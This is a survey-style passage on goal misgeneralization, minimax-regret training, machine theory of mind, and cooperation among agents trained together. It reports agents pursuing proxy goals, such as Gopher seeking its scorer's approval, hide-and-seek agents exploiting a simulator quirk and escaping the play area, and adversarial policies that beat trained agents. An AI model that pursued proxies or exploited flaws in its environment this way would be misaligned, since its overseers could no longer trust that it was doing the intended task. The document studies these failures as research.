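For example, an object that leads another by 200 points has a 76% chance of being picked. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, 190 of which were trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

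This is good evidence that agents can have orderly preferences far outside their training. It is compatible with the inconsistent behavior that Mini and colleagues found, because averaging over 100 random mazes hides any effect of which object was closer.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with their gem and line. But the pattern was uneven. An agent trained on red crosses mostly sought crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly sought red things. Black was the weakest feature of the four shapes and three colours, probably because the maze walls were black too. Whether agents prefer shape or colour depends on the drawings and the network, so how the fruit is drawn in a simulated orchard could determine whether the pickers seek red things or round things.

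Earlier goals also left traces. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature grew stronger and the new one took hold only weakly. Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w. An object's value v depends on the hidden numbers and on the object's features φ:

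v = φ · S w

The table S represents how easily the network learns each feature and how readily it confuses one with another. The predicted chance that the agent goes to an object instead of running out of time is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The model simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = σ(v) + τ · h(σ(v))

where h is entropy, which is highest when the chance is 50%. The constant τ therefore sets how far from certainty training stops. With no second object in the maze, it stops when v = 1/τ, which leaves the hidden numbers at

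w_new = w + ((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) · Sᵀφ

The fitted value of τ was about 0.70, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn, the network never confuses them, and the hidden numbers start at zero. Under these assumptions, an agent that trains on red crosses and then on red rings ends up as follows.

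| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

When the second stage starts, red already provides half the value required for a red ring. Red and ring share the remaining 0.72, and training stops. The agent still values crosses twice as much as rings, and if it picks either a red cross or a red ring, it will pick the cross 59% of the time. If the first goal had been a blue cross, ring would have gained the full 0.72. Reversing the two stages would swap the numbers for cross and ring.

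Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 constants to all 298 agents. They measured error by KL divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. No model that adds up feature values could have got below 0.125, so this one achieved about 89% of the possible improvement. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the agents with two stages much better than guessing did (0.185 against 0.378). What these agents had trained on mattered much more than the order of the stages. A version of the model that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, but one that ignored only the order did nearly as well on the full data.

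The persistence of early goals supports part of Ngo's story about the chief executive who keeps an old desire for resources. However, these agents weren't devious. In most cases the second stage contained no crosses, so a leftover preference for crosses didn't lower the agents' reward and training didn't discourage it. Brown and Young also used one network design, one algorithm and a single random seed for each agent, so their results don't capture the differences between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. The model may do less well with goals that aren't simple combinations of a colour and a shape.

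### Training on the levels that matter

Langosco and colleagues could expose the problem by moving the coin because they already knew that the agent was confusing the coin with the end of the level. Developers usually won't know what their agent is confusing, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the training program search for levels that reveal such confusions.

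The search relies on regret, which is the shortfall between what a policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. A mouse that pursues the proxy goal of going to the corner earns an average of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, only 0.001 less than a mouse that always finds the cheese. Ordinary training can easily stop before it corrects so small a loss. But in the one level where the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse earns 0 when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1, the highest possible. If it is later put in a house where the cheese is hardly ever in the corner, it will earn almost nothing.

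Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about agents that pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. The first assumes that ordinary training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. It concerns distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce return by more than some amount C. If these levels make up no more than a share ε of training, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy perfectly. If they make up a share β of levels after training, that policy's average return will fall short of the best by more than β × C. For example, if β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on inductive bias.

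The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. In this approach, called minimax regret, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to do as well as possible against that adversary. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so a policy could act perfectly in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum is within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training, because the adversary could have chosen that mixture. The theorem covers only levels that the simulator can generate.

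Real adversaries are less thorough than ideal ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one method that stores and replays high-regret levels, and another, ACCEL, that also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both methods require the best possible score in a level. The researchers either estimated it from the agent's best score on that level or calculated it exactly with a maze-solving program, which most developers wouldn't have.

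They compared these methods with ordinary training in three games: one where the cheese was usually in a corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Agents with ordinary training pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues' 2% figure for CoinRun therefore can't be relied on for other games. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages. ACCEL with exact scores worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

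ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests when it used estimated scores. Agents rarely earned much by luck in the levels with few chests, so the best score on record there was low. The program therefore rated those levels as offering little room for improvement and chose others. The methods also worked poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the adversary has to come across a level before it can replay it. ACCEL could overcome even a complete absence of such levels, but only if its random changes could create them.

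Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will improve as AI does, since a more capable system should be a better adversary. Such a system would plausibly be better at finding levels with high regret, but it won't correct the reward function. The proof assumes that the reward is right in unusual levels, which are the ones the designers are least likely to have thought about. For example, if the scoring program in an orchard game mistakes a red ball for ripe fruit, an agent that correctly leaves the ball alone will have high measured regret, and the adversary will create more levels with red balls until the agent learns to take them. Regret is also a crude measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible one can't distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophe.

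### From small networks to large ones

The RL agents in these experiments were small by current standards, and most learned everything they knew from one game. Large language models are pretrained on text before they act as agents, so there is a reasonable case for expecting different results from them.

Training gave a CoinRun agent no reason to form a concept of a coin separate from the place where coins were. A large pretrained model already has that concept before its first episode, and developers can tell it that they want the coin. Shah and colleagues list larger scale and pretraining among the things that often make systems more robust. They also acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to fail and so provide little evidence about how often failures happen in practice. Some of the failures also went away when modest variety of the right kind was added to training.

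However, a larger network doesn't help a reward distinguish between two goals that fit it equally well. An agent can also have the relevant information and not act on it, as happened with the agent that followed its partner into penalties. A large model's extra knowledge also lets it pursue new proxies, such as the approval of whoever is scoring it. Shah and colleagues give an example from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sums that each had two unknown values, which it had to ask for before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, it asked what 6 was, although its instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values.

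Gopher is an old model, and asking a redundant question does no harm. Still, the second argument seems right about what can happen, and the first is right that we can't tell from these experiments how often it happens. Specific findings, such as the preference for crosses or the 2% of moved coins, probably won't carry over to large models, but asking what never varied in training should still be useful. For example, a grader always scores the work in the simulated workplaces where language-model agents now train.

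## Do agents trained together learn accurate models of one another?

The game agent that followed its partner from one penalty to the next could track where the partner was going but could not tell whether the partner knew the right order. Cannell is more optimistic about agents that grow up in a society and expects them to learn what others value as a by-product of living among them, but whether they do depends on what training rewards.

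### When a model of the opponent pays

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a player who picks each move with probability one third averages 0 against every possible opponent. This player needs no model of its opponent, and nobody can exploit it. But if the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, then playing paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round.

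An agent can earn that 0.4 with very little understanding of its opponent. If it trains against only this one, it can learn to play paper every time. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can remove even this small incentive to learn about the opponent. A copy that keeps losing with rock learns to play it less, and if both players end up choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability, neither can predict the other's next move better than chance.

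Now suppose the agent meets three opponents equally often, one that favours rock, one that favours paper and one that favours scissors, each by the same 60–20–20 split. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 against the first, 0 against the second and −0.4 against the third, which averages to 0. An agent that can tell the opponents apart earns 0.4 against all three, and it can start to tell them apart from their moves. After seeing an unknown opponent play rock once, the agent should raise the probability that this opponent favours rock from 1/3 to 0.6, and playing paper next earns 0.16 on average. After two rocks in a row, paper earns 0.29 on average. Training therefore rewards an accurate model only where partners vary and where predicting them changes what the agent should do.

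The model in this example could be a simple tally of moves, which is much less than people usually mean by understanding someone. In the orchard, an agent that has worked beside one picker for a year may predict that picker's every step but fail to predict a picker who started this morning. An agent might also represent what a picker believes separately from what is true. If somebody moves the ladder from the shed to the gate while the picker is at lunch, such an agent expects the picker to go to the shed. An agent may also have all this information and not use it when deciding what to do.

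Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built this ability into an agent. The agent stores its own beliefs separately from its estimate of the other agent's beliefs, and before each move it uses that estimate to predict what the other agent would do. In one test, two agents at opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid had to swap places. Two ordinary planners each took the shortest route, collided in the middle and stayed stuck. When one agent modelled the other's beliefs, it predicted that the other would go through the middle and went round. Because this model was designed rather than learned, the result shows what such a model can do, but not whether training would produce one.

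### A network trained to predict

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that a network can learn to predict other agents. Its network, ToMnet, condenses an agent's behaviour in some past episodes into a short list of numbers. It then combines these numbers with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to predict what the agent will do next.

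In one experiment, the agents moved around 11 × 11 grids containing four objects, and each agent had its own favourite. After watching an agent in one grid, ToMnet could predict which object it would go for in another. Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalised movement for 20% of the agents, so those agents usually went to the nearest object. ToMnet learned to treat a long detour as strong evidence that an agent liked an object, and a short trip as weaker evidence.

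ToMnet could also predict the behavior of agents it had not trained on, within limits. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on another 120 from different random seeds. Both sets contained the same kinds of agent: some were blind, some saw only a 5 × 5 window and had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet learned to distinguish these kinds without labels. In a simpler experiment, however, it predicted new agents best when they were of a kind it had trained on.

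Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. An agent saw its favourite object but had to walk away to reach something else first. Meanwhile, the object sometimes changed places with another, either in the agent's view or out of it. An agent that missed the swap would head back to the old location, and they report that ToMnet passed the test by predicting this.

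ToMnet learned something closer to a model of beliefs than a fixed rule about behaviour. A rule such as "agents don't react to changes more than two squares away", which is as far as a 5 × 5 window reaches, would be a simpler explanation. But the researchers also trained a version to report what agents believed, and it could infer from behaviour alone how much each agent could see, which a single fixed rule would not do.

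ToMnet never had to act, though. Its training scored its predictions directly, and it could see the whole grid. An agent in a simulated society is rewarded for something other than prediction, so if it learns about its neighbours at all, it does so as a by-product.

### What the capture-the-flag agents knew

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents under those harder conditions. The agents played capture the flag, in which two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. They played it in a 3D video game and saw only the pixels on their own screens. Thirty agents trained together on randomly generated maps, as both teammates and opponents, and nobody trained them to predict one another.

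Jaderberg and colleagues tested what an agent knew by listing 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and trying to answer each one from the agent's internal activity with a simple classifier. This worked for many of the questions. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the classifier scored 91% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by plain self-play. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The agents learned about the bases and flags first, and about their teammates' situation later.

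This knowledge carried over to strangers. Agents could play in teams with people they had never met, and a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players with experience of such games. Two professional game testers then practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents, looking for weaknesses, but won only 25% of the games.

The evidence that agents model one another's beliefs and goals is weaker. The facts the researchers describe concern flags, locations and recent events, and a player can know that a teammate has the flag without knowing what the teammate is thinking. Being able to read a fact from an agent's network also doesn't show that the agent uses it. The agents' behaviour is slight evidence that they do. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, which they could hardly have done without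 using that information. Later they mostly stopped doing this and defended their base more.

### What a sufficiently general agent must know

Experiments like these show what particular agents learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach the shed, then the gate". The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the rules never change, and the agent sees the whole state. Suppose that on every goal with up to n stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another particular state. Somebody who can only give the agent goals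 and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001.

The proof uses an agent's choices between bets to work out what the agent expects. Suppose that shaking a certain branch drops an apple 30% of the time. The agent has to shake it 20 times and choose in advance between two targets, "at most k apples" and "more than k apples". A good agent chooses the more likely target, which is "more than k" for every k up to 5 and "at most k" from 6 upwards. Its choices therefore show that it expects about six apples. This works however the agent was built. In a simulated world with 20 states, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

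Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if we can learn nothing about P from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. This includes even agents that see nothing. The goals in the proof refer to the real state of the world, so a blind agent can achieve one without knowing it has, but it still has to know the probabilities to choose the option more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

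The theorem covers another agent's behavior only if that behavior follows fixed rules. If a second picker in the orchard always has a 70% chance of unlocking the gate each morning, that habit is part of the environment, and a general enough agent must know it. The agent needn't know whether the picker wants the pears behind the gate or is just following orders. If the picker is still learning, the rules keep changing, so the theorem doesn't apply to most agents that train together. The picker's beliefs are also hidden, and Cifuentes's version of the theorem could cover them only if the agent were good at achieving goals defined by those beliefs, such as making the picker think that the ladder is in the shed.

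Richens and colleagues stress that the proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. They also note that the goals in the proof are simple navigation tasks for a single agent, and suggest that abilities other researchers attribute to the complexity of social life, including reasoning about intentions, could arise without a society. If so, a simulated society may not be the only way to get agents that can model others.

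### Private codes

Agents that train together can predict one another very well and still be useless with other partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons, A to D. Bob sees which button she pressed and guesses the number. He scores 1 if right and -1 if wrong. Either player can opt out of a round for a score of 0.

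Suppose one pair learns to use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another pair happens to learn the same code with B and C swapped. Each pair earns 1 every round. But if Alice from one pair plays with Bob from the other, he interprets her messages using his perfect model of the Alice he trained with, so he is right about 1 and 4 but wrong about 2 and 3, and they average 0.

Bob could do much better if he were less sure of Alice's code. A game lasts 16 rounds, and the players see the right number after each. If Bob opted out the first time he saw each of three buttons and worked out the fourth by elimination, he would lose at most three points with any Alice who used a consistent code. Training with a single Alice never rewards him for doing this.

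Something similar happens in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen to prepare and serve soup. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that program. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents trained with the imitator seemed to do better because they adapted to the person. A planning agent also benefited from a model of its human-like partner, but only when the model was exact, so an approximate model may not help much in such a small kitchen.

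A striking example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. A pair could agree, for instance, that a hint about red means "play your newest card". Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with their own partners but less than 3 with agents from other runs of the same training program.

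Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy, other-play, with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9. Other-play trains agents to find such solutions by randomly relabelling interchangeable items, such as the nine levers or the colours in Hanabi, for one of the partners, so that a code that depends on the labels stops working. This raised Hanabi scores with separately trained partners to between about 15 and 22, depending on training details.

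Other-play lets an agent avoid having to guess a stranger's code, but it doesn't help the agent work out a code the stranger already has. It also requires the designers to know in advance which things are interchangeable.

### Opponents from outside the population

When agents train by competing, their opponents find only some of their mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues took agents that had learned simulated sports by self-play, stopped their learning, and trained new opponents purely to beat them. In a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the new blocker won 86% of the time, mostly without blocking the runner. It collapsed on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner fell over. The runner did much better when the experimenters hid the blocker's position from it.

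Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) did the same to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

A rock-paper-scissors player that actually chooses each move a third of the time has no weakness like this. Self-play may bring an agent close to such a strategy in the situations that come up in training but leave it vulnerable in others. The runner evidently responded to what it saw of the blocker in a way that made sense only for normal blockers. The Go result is weaker evidence about how agents model one another, because KataGo's main error was to misjudge the board, specifically the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones.

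### Widening the range of partners

Training with more varied partners can teach an agent to consider what its partner wants, but only if those partners have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent that had trained with partners of many skill levels and habits, all of whom were trying to make onion soup. When its human partner preferred tomatoes and carried only those, the agent still added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. The paper addresses this by including training partners with a range of preferences, even ones that the game scores poorly.

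*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) focuses on partners with different working habits. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely statistically significant. In about 47% of the situations that arose with people, one of the training conventions probably explained what was happening.

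A larger population can also make an agent less responsive to individual partners. In the guessing game, Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob trained with more and more Alices stopped adapting to each one and settled on a compromise that worked tolerably with most of them. They instead divide the training partners into groups whose members play well with one another's partners, and train a specialist for each group. A separate network then predicts a new partner's intentions, such as "pick up an onion from the pile", and uses them to choose which specialist plays.

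In six of seven Overcooked kitchens, this approach matched or beat a single agent trained with all the partners. In the hardest kitchen, both approaches improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75, and the specialists improved more. The specialists did worse without explicit prediction, but scores fell only slightly when Ni and colleagues had the network predict the game's six basic actions instead of their 44 intentions. Predicting a partner's next action was therefore nearly as useful for choosing a specialist as predicting what the partner was trying to achieve.

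Varying the world can help agents learn to work with new partners, even if their training partner stays the same. Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play in an enormous number of randomly generated kitchens. These agents worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained with many partners in few kitchens. A likely reason is that keeping out of a partner's way is useful in any kitchen, unlike a routine developed with one training partner, such as always taking the left-hand counter.

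An agent might also learn to model others by first modeling itself. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) train each agent to infer its own goal and beliefs from its past actions, check the result against its actual goal and beliefs, and then apply the same inference to others. In simulated battles based on the game StarCraft, the method achieved a 54% higher win rate than comparable methods after limited training. The method should work best when the others are similar to the agent, which is a reasonable assumption about teammates in a simulation but a much riskier one about people.

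### Language models that predict one another's reasoning

A language-model agent has been trained on a great deal of text about people and their motives before it meets a partner, so it starts far ahead of a game-playing network. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further training could improve the agent's model of its partner. Two agents played together, both copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. One copy had to produce, from its own view of the game, ten lists of numbers that matched the internal activity behind the other's reasoning. After training, the agent generated these lists before each decision and took them into account.

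Training raised the agent's average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7. Telling the untrained model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4, while showing it the partner's real plans raised it to 117.7. Training therefore produced about half the gain that came from seeing the partner's real plans. It also helped when the partner wasn't a copy of the agent. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that it had never trained with, the trained agent's team scored 17.3 points more than the untrained agent's.

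The researchers also asked the agent direct questions about its partner, each with six possible answers, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Question | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| What does your partner think you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Which subtask is your partner pursuing? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will your partner do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

This is the best evidence here that a trained agent can represent a partner's beliefs and goals, predict what strangers will do and use those predictions when it acts. Its model of its partner is still poor, because it is wrong about the partner's beliefs nearly half the time. Since it trained with a copy of itself, it may also have learned partly to use itself as a model of its partner. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends starting this way with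 unfamiliar agents and then continually updating the model with experience.

Cuzzolin adds that most researchers who have tested language models for theory of mind doubt that the models have it, partly because trivial changes to a test can make a model fail. Some of those tests used models that are now several years old. Researchers also lack an agreed standard for settling the question. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientists' and engineers' ideas of what theory of mind is.

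The more important limitation for simulated societies is how the agent learned. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained it with its partner's private reasoning as the right answer, much as Rabinowitz and colleagues scored ToMnet on its predictions, rather than using reinforcement learning on the game's score. Laidlaw's Minecraft assistant also needed separate training in prediction before it was much help. So there is good evidence that agents can learn to model one another when developers train them to do it, but much less evidence that they will do so accurately when developers reward only the outcome.

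The trained language model also used its predictions to cooperate and to compete. In a game about secret codes, its win rate rose from 10.4% to 14.8% when it had to decode its teammate's clues, and from 87.4% to 93.5% when it had to intercept the other team's code.

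## Does training with others make agents care about them?

Knowing what somebody wants is useful both for helping them and for getting in their way, as the game about secret codes showed. A simple formula separates this knowledge from what the agent does with it:

U = own payoff + w · (estimate of the other's payoff)

U is the effective utility inferred from the agent's choices, and w is the weight it gives to the other's success. Suppose the orchard agent has worked out that the second picker wants the pears at the top of a tall tree.

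| What the agent does | Own payoff | Other's payoff | U if w = 1 | U if w = 0 | U if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the ladder for the picker | 2 | 6 | **8** | 2 | −4 |
| Ignores the picker | 3 | 3 | 6 | **3** | 0 |
| Hides the ladder | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The best choice in each column is in bold. The agent helps if w is 1, ignores the picker if w is 0 and hides the ladder if w is −1, using the same accurate estimate of what the picker wants each time. An agent that wrongly thought the picker wanted apples would be worse at both helping and harming.

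An agent's w can be hard to infer from its behaviour. The agent loses a point whether it helps or harms the picker, so it will ignore the picker for any w between −1/3 and 1/3. An agent with w = 0 may also hold the ladder if the picker will return the favour tomorrow. To find out whether an agent's cooperation is a goal or a strategy, experimenters have to change its partners, its payoffs or what it can observe, and see whether it still helps when helping no longer benefits it.

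People learn to understand others while also depending on them for trust, reputation and company. Alon and colleagues think it is unclear whether an artificial agent could have that understanding without the motives that accompany it in people. The understanding and the motives are at least separate terms in the formula, and designers can give any weight to other agents' points in the reward function. The trained agent may learn a different weight, as with any learned goal.

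### Selfish agents in rich and poor worlds

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied social dilemmas in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* by training pairs of agents, each rewarded only for its own points. In a social dilemma, each player has a reason to act in a way that leaves both worse off if both do it. In one version of the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

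Cooperating is a single choice in that game, but in a sequential social dilemma, cooperating or defecting is a policy that the agent has to learn. One of the games was Gathering, where two agents collect apples worth a point each. Each agent can also fire a beam at the other. A hit earns no points, but two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful and removals were short. A selfish agent would do the same. Suppose an apple appears every 10 steps and two agents share them equally. An agent that spends 4 steps removing its rival for the next 50 misses 0.2 of an apple but gains 2.5, because it gets all five new apples instead of half of them. If there were enough apples for both agents to collect them as fast as they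 could walk, removing the rival would gain nothing.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. Increasing that distance, or the bonus for catching the prey together, led to more joint captures. Some wolves met up before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. An agent that cared only about its own reward would do this too, even though it looks friendlier than firing beams.

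Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, so more capable agents weren't generally more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each behaviour is to learn, since aiming a beam takes more skill than collecting apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily.

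The researchers also paired peaceful agents from rich worlds with aggressive ones from poor worlds. The peaceful agents typically didn't fire back, so they stayed peaceful even with a different kind of partner. This is weak evidence of goodwill, because agents that had always had plenty of apples may never have learned to aim.

### Helping teammates and trapping opponents

In hide-and-seek, agents have a reason to help some players and harm others. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gains a point if the seekers can't see any hider and loses one otherwise. Seekers get the opposite score. Nobody scores during the first 40% of each episode, when the seekers can't move and the hiders have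 time to prepare.

The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages.

| Approximate episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
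| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Agents can ride boxes because a quirk in the simulation lets them push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. Some hiders also found they could leave the play area while shielded by boxes. The reward function has no terms for boxes or ramps. These behaviors fit the expectation in *Multi-agent safety* that agents' most interesting abilities would come from interacting with one another.

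The hiders cooperated effectively. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. But the agents on both teams used the same network, and its input included each agent's team. The same parameters therefore led an agent to help those labelled as teammates and obstruct those labelled as opponents. If the network gave any weight to another agent's success, that weight was positive for teammates and negative for opponents.

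A variation on the game shows how effectively agents can harm others. Baker and colleagues asked three hiders to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, with each piece worth 3 points to the seekers and −3 to the hiders. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. When they finished, the third quickly grabbed a box to build the trap, without blocking the other two's way out.

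The researchers also tested whether hide-and-seek training helped agents learn five new tasks, such as remembering where they had started or putting boxes on marked spots. The training gave them a slight advantage in three. Each task involved only one agent, so the results don't show whether a hider would help a former teammate when the game no longer rewarded helping.

### Sharing the reward

The hide-and-seek agents played with copies of themselves. To see how agents treat strangers, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, created 21 games with more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can train in a game for any length of time, then are tested in it with their parameters fixed, alongside agents they have never met. These strangers are the minority in some scenarios and the majority in others, where the tested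 agents have to fit in with established habits.

The team trained agents with three RL algorithms, and also trained a "prosocial" version of each in which all players shared their points equally. Sharing points is the most direct way to reward an agent for caring about others, since everyone's points count the same.

On average, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the ordinary agents did. This was partly because they were harder to train. When eight players share their points, one that stands still gets the same reward as one that does all the work, so it is hard to learn from the reward which actions were useful. But in two of the games, prosocial agents did about as well as ordinary agents in training, and with strangers they still scored closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate, which made them easy for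 defectors to exploit.

We should expect an agent with w = 1 to be exploited, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. If its partner defects, cooperating gives the pair 0 + 4 = 4 points and defecting gives them 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that values both players' points equally will keep cooperating. The main Melting Pot score counts only the tested agents' own points, so this kind of generosity lowers it. A second measure counted the strangers' points, which were higher on average with prosocial agents than with ordinary ones. The main exceptions were the games that prosocial agents had failed to learn.

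This is some evidence that concern for others carried over to new partners, but habit could also explain it. One of the two games with poor results was Bach or Stravinsky, in which players get nothing unless they both choose the same thing. An agent that wanted the pair to do well should give way to a new partner that won't change its choice. The low scores there suggest that at least some agents had learned routines that worked with their training partners but had not learned to pursue the shared success those routines produced.

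Prosocial training was still better than the alternative in Clean Up, a version of the game in which somebody has to leave the apples to clean the water. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

Doing well with strangers isn't reliable evidence of a cooperative disposition either. In a later contest, the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 unseen Melting Pot scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities from the demands of the scenarios in which it did well. The top entries tended to do best in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner used a policy written by hand for the particular games.

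### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Sharing points requires somebody to control every agent's reward. Agents that belong to different companies will often have separate rewards, so researchers have looked for ways to get selfish learners to cooperate.

Two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can cooperate if both play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. But ordinary RL agents usually learn to defect. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the world, so it ignores how its own behaviour affects what the other learns.

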